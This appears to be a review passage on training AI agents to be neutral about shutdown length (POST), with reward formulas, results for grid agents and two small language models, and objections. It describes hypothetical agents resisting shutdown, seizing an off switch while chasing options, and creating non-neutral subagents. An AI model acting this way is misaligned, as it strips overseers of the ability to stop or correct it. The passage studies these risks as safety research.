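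Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* that learning to choose at random need not make an agent resist shutdown half the time, because resisting usually means giving something up. An agent that made that sacrifice would be like someone who decides to settle a question by tossing a coin and then pays to bias the coin.

### The training method and its results

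The method gives an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing the same length. The agent goes through a series of runs in the same small grid, where it can collect coins and press a button that delays shutdown. For each coin it receives

reward = λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here c is the value of the coin, and m is the most the agent could collect in a run of that length. N is the number of earlier runs in the series that had the same length, i is the number of the current run, k is the number of possible lengths, and λ is a constant between 0 and 1.

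Suppose λ is 0.9, there are two lengths, and the agent has just completed one short run. If it collects as many coins as it can, a second short run earns 0.9⁰·⁵ ≈ 0.95 and a long run earns 0.9⁻⁰·⁵ ≈ 1.05. The agent can't remember its earlier runs, so it can't alternate. Thornley and colleagues prove that it gets the most reward by choosing each length with equal probability and collecting as many coins as possible either way.

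Two scores measure the results. Usefulness is the share of the available coins that an agent collects, given the length of its run. Neutrality is the entropy of the agent's choice between run lengths, which is at most 1 bit when there are two lengths.

Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended the method to neural networks and tested them in unfamiliar grids. The networks were 11 or 18 per cent more useful than ones with ordinary training, depending on the learning algorithm. A later version of *Towards Shutdownable Agents* adds results for two small language models, which chose between short and long courses of action described in words:

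| System | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agents, ordinary reward | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| Simple agents, new reward | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Neural networks, new reward (two algorithms) | 0.74 and 0.74 | 0.75 and 0.77 |
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 1.00 | 0.01 |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, before training | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, after training | 1.00 | 1.00 |

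The language models then faced a kind of choice they hadn't seen in training. As in the example with values of 10 and 30, they could make a long run more likely by accepting a lower score for each length. The average probability that they would do so fell after training from 62 to 30 per cent for Qwen and from 42 to 23 per cent for Llama. This is some evidence that training on simple choices carries over to uncertain ones, though the trained models still accepted lower scores fairly often.

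Before the new training, a model that gave something up to run longer wasn't showing an intrinsic preference for running, because the trade raised its expected total score. One control experiment is closer to the cost test. In it, influencing shutdown lowered both the expected total score and the score for each length, so a model that did it would be giving up points only to change when it stopped. After training, Qwen only weakly avoided doing this. The weakness of that avoidance may be left over from learning to choose at random, and the result concerns how long the model runs, not how many options it has while running.

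Another control showed that Llama had become reluctant to influence shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length. A neutral agent should have taken the better score, so Llama seems to have learned a cruder rule than neutrality.

### Liking options without caring about survival

POST places almost no limits on preferences between trajectories of equal length. Thornley's examples are an agent that wants paperclips and one that wants money in its user's bank account, but an agent could also want options. Suppose an agent will run for either ten or twenty hours, and can spend its time in a room with two doors or a hall with five. POST allows it to prefer the hall for either running time, and even to give up coins for doors it knows it will never use. It would then pass the cost test for an intrinsic preference for options, but it would not give up coins to run for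 twenty hours instead of ten.

An agent could also have the opposite preferences, choosing twenty hours in a locked cupboard over ten in the hall because it cares only about staying switched on. Designers can therefore make an agent care about options or survival without caring about the other. The maximum occupancy principle combines the two only because its formula covers the agent's whole future.

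Keeping them apart may be harder in practice. Thornley and colleagues' argument that neutral agents won't resist shutdown assumes that, for every way of resisting, there is a way of allowing shutdown that the agent likes at least as much for every length of run and more for some length. An agent that likes options could break this condition, because POST removes only one reason for interfering with shutdown. Suppose the control room that contains its off switch also leads to the hall. The agent might force its way in to reach the hall's five doors, which it wants however long it runs, and end up in control of the switch.

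### Objections to the proposal

Incomplete preferences can lead an agent to make bad trades. Suppose an agent expects a long run with 300 coins. It has no preference between this and a short run with 2 coins, so it may swap. It also has no preference between the short run and a long run with 3 coins, so it may swap again and end up 297 coins worse off. An agent that foresaw such losses might replace its incomplete preferences with complete ones. Thornley replies that the agent can avoid the losses through resolute choice, by planning not to end up with something worse than it started with. Some philosophers think resolute choice is irrational, but his proposal only requires building a machine that does it.

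Thorstad objects that the scores overstate how useful neutral agents are. In the example with 2 coins in a short run and 3 in a long one, a neutral agent collects 2.5 on average, while an agent that always delays shutdown collects 3. If the long run offers 300, the averages are 151 and 300. Both agents get a usefulness score of 1 in both cases, because the score compares each run only with the best run of the same length. Thorstad thinks longer runs are often better because an agent can do more good in them.

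Cullen and colleagues recognise that their measure differs from ordinary usefulness. Counting total coins would reward agents for preferring long runs, which is the preference the researchers want to avoid. Thornley argues that a neutral agent in the real world would act as if it couldn't affect its chance of shutdown, and would otherwise pursue its goals as usual. If so, it would not keep switching itself off at random. But some useful work depends on staying on. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a neutral delivery robot may have no reason to go out of its way to recharge, even with a parcel still to deliver.

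Thorstad suggests that agents could instead learn to respond to requests. His dog would rather eat what it finds on a walk, but drops it when he asks. Similarly, an agent could prefer to keep working until someone asks it to stop. Biyani's agents usually behaved this way when they could check who was asking. Thornley agrees that developers should train agents to do what people want and to be averse to resisting shutdown. He offers POST as a third line of defence in case both fail, and expects it to be easier to instil because it doesn't depend on complicated human preferences.

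A neutral agent might also create other agents that aren't neutral. In the discussion of *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, a defender of the proposal accepts that POST alone doesn't rule this out. He replies that the easiest agents to make are exact copies, which would be neutral too. He adds that a neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to hide its actions to avoid an early shutdown, so people would have a better chance of noticing the new agents and stopping them.
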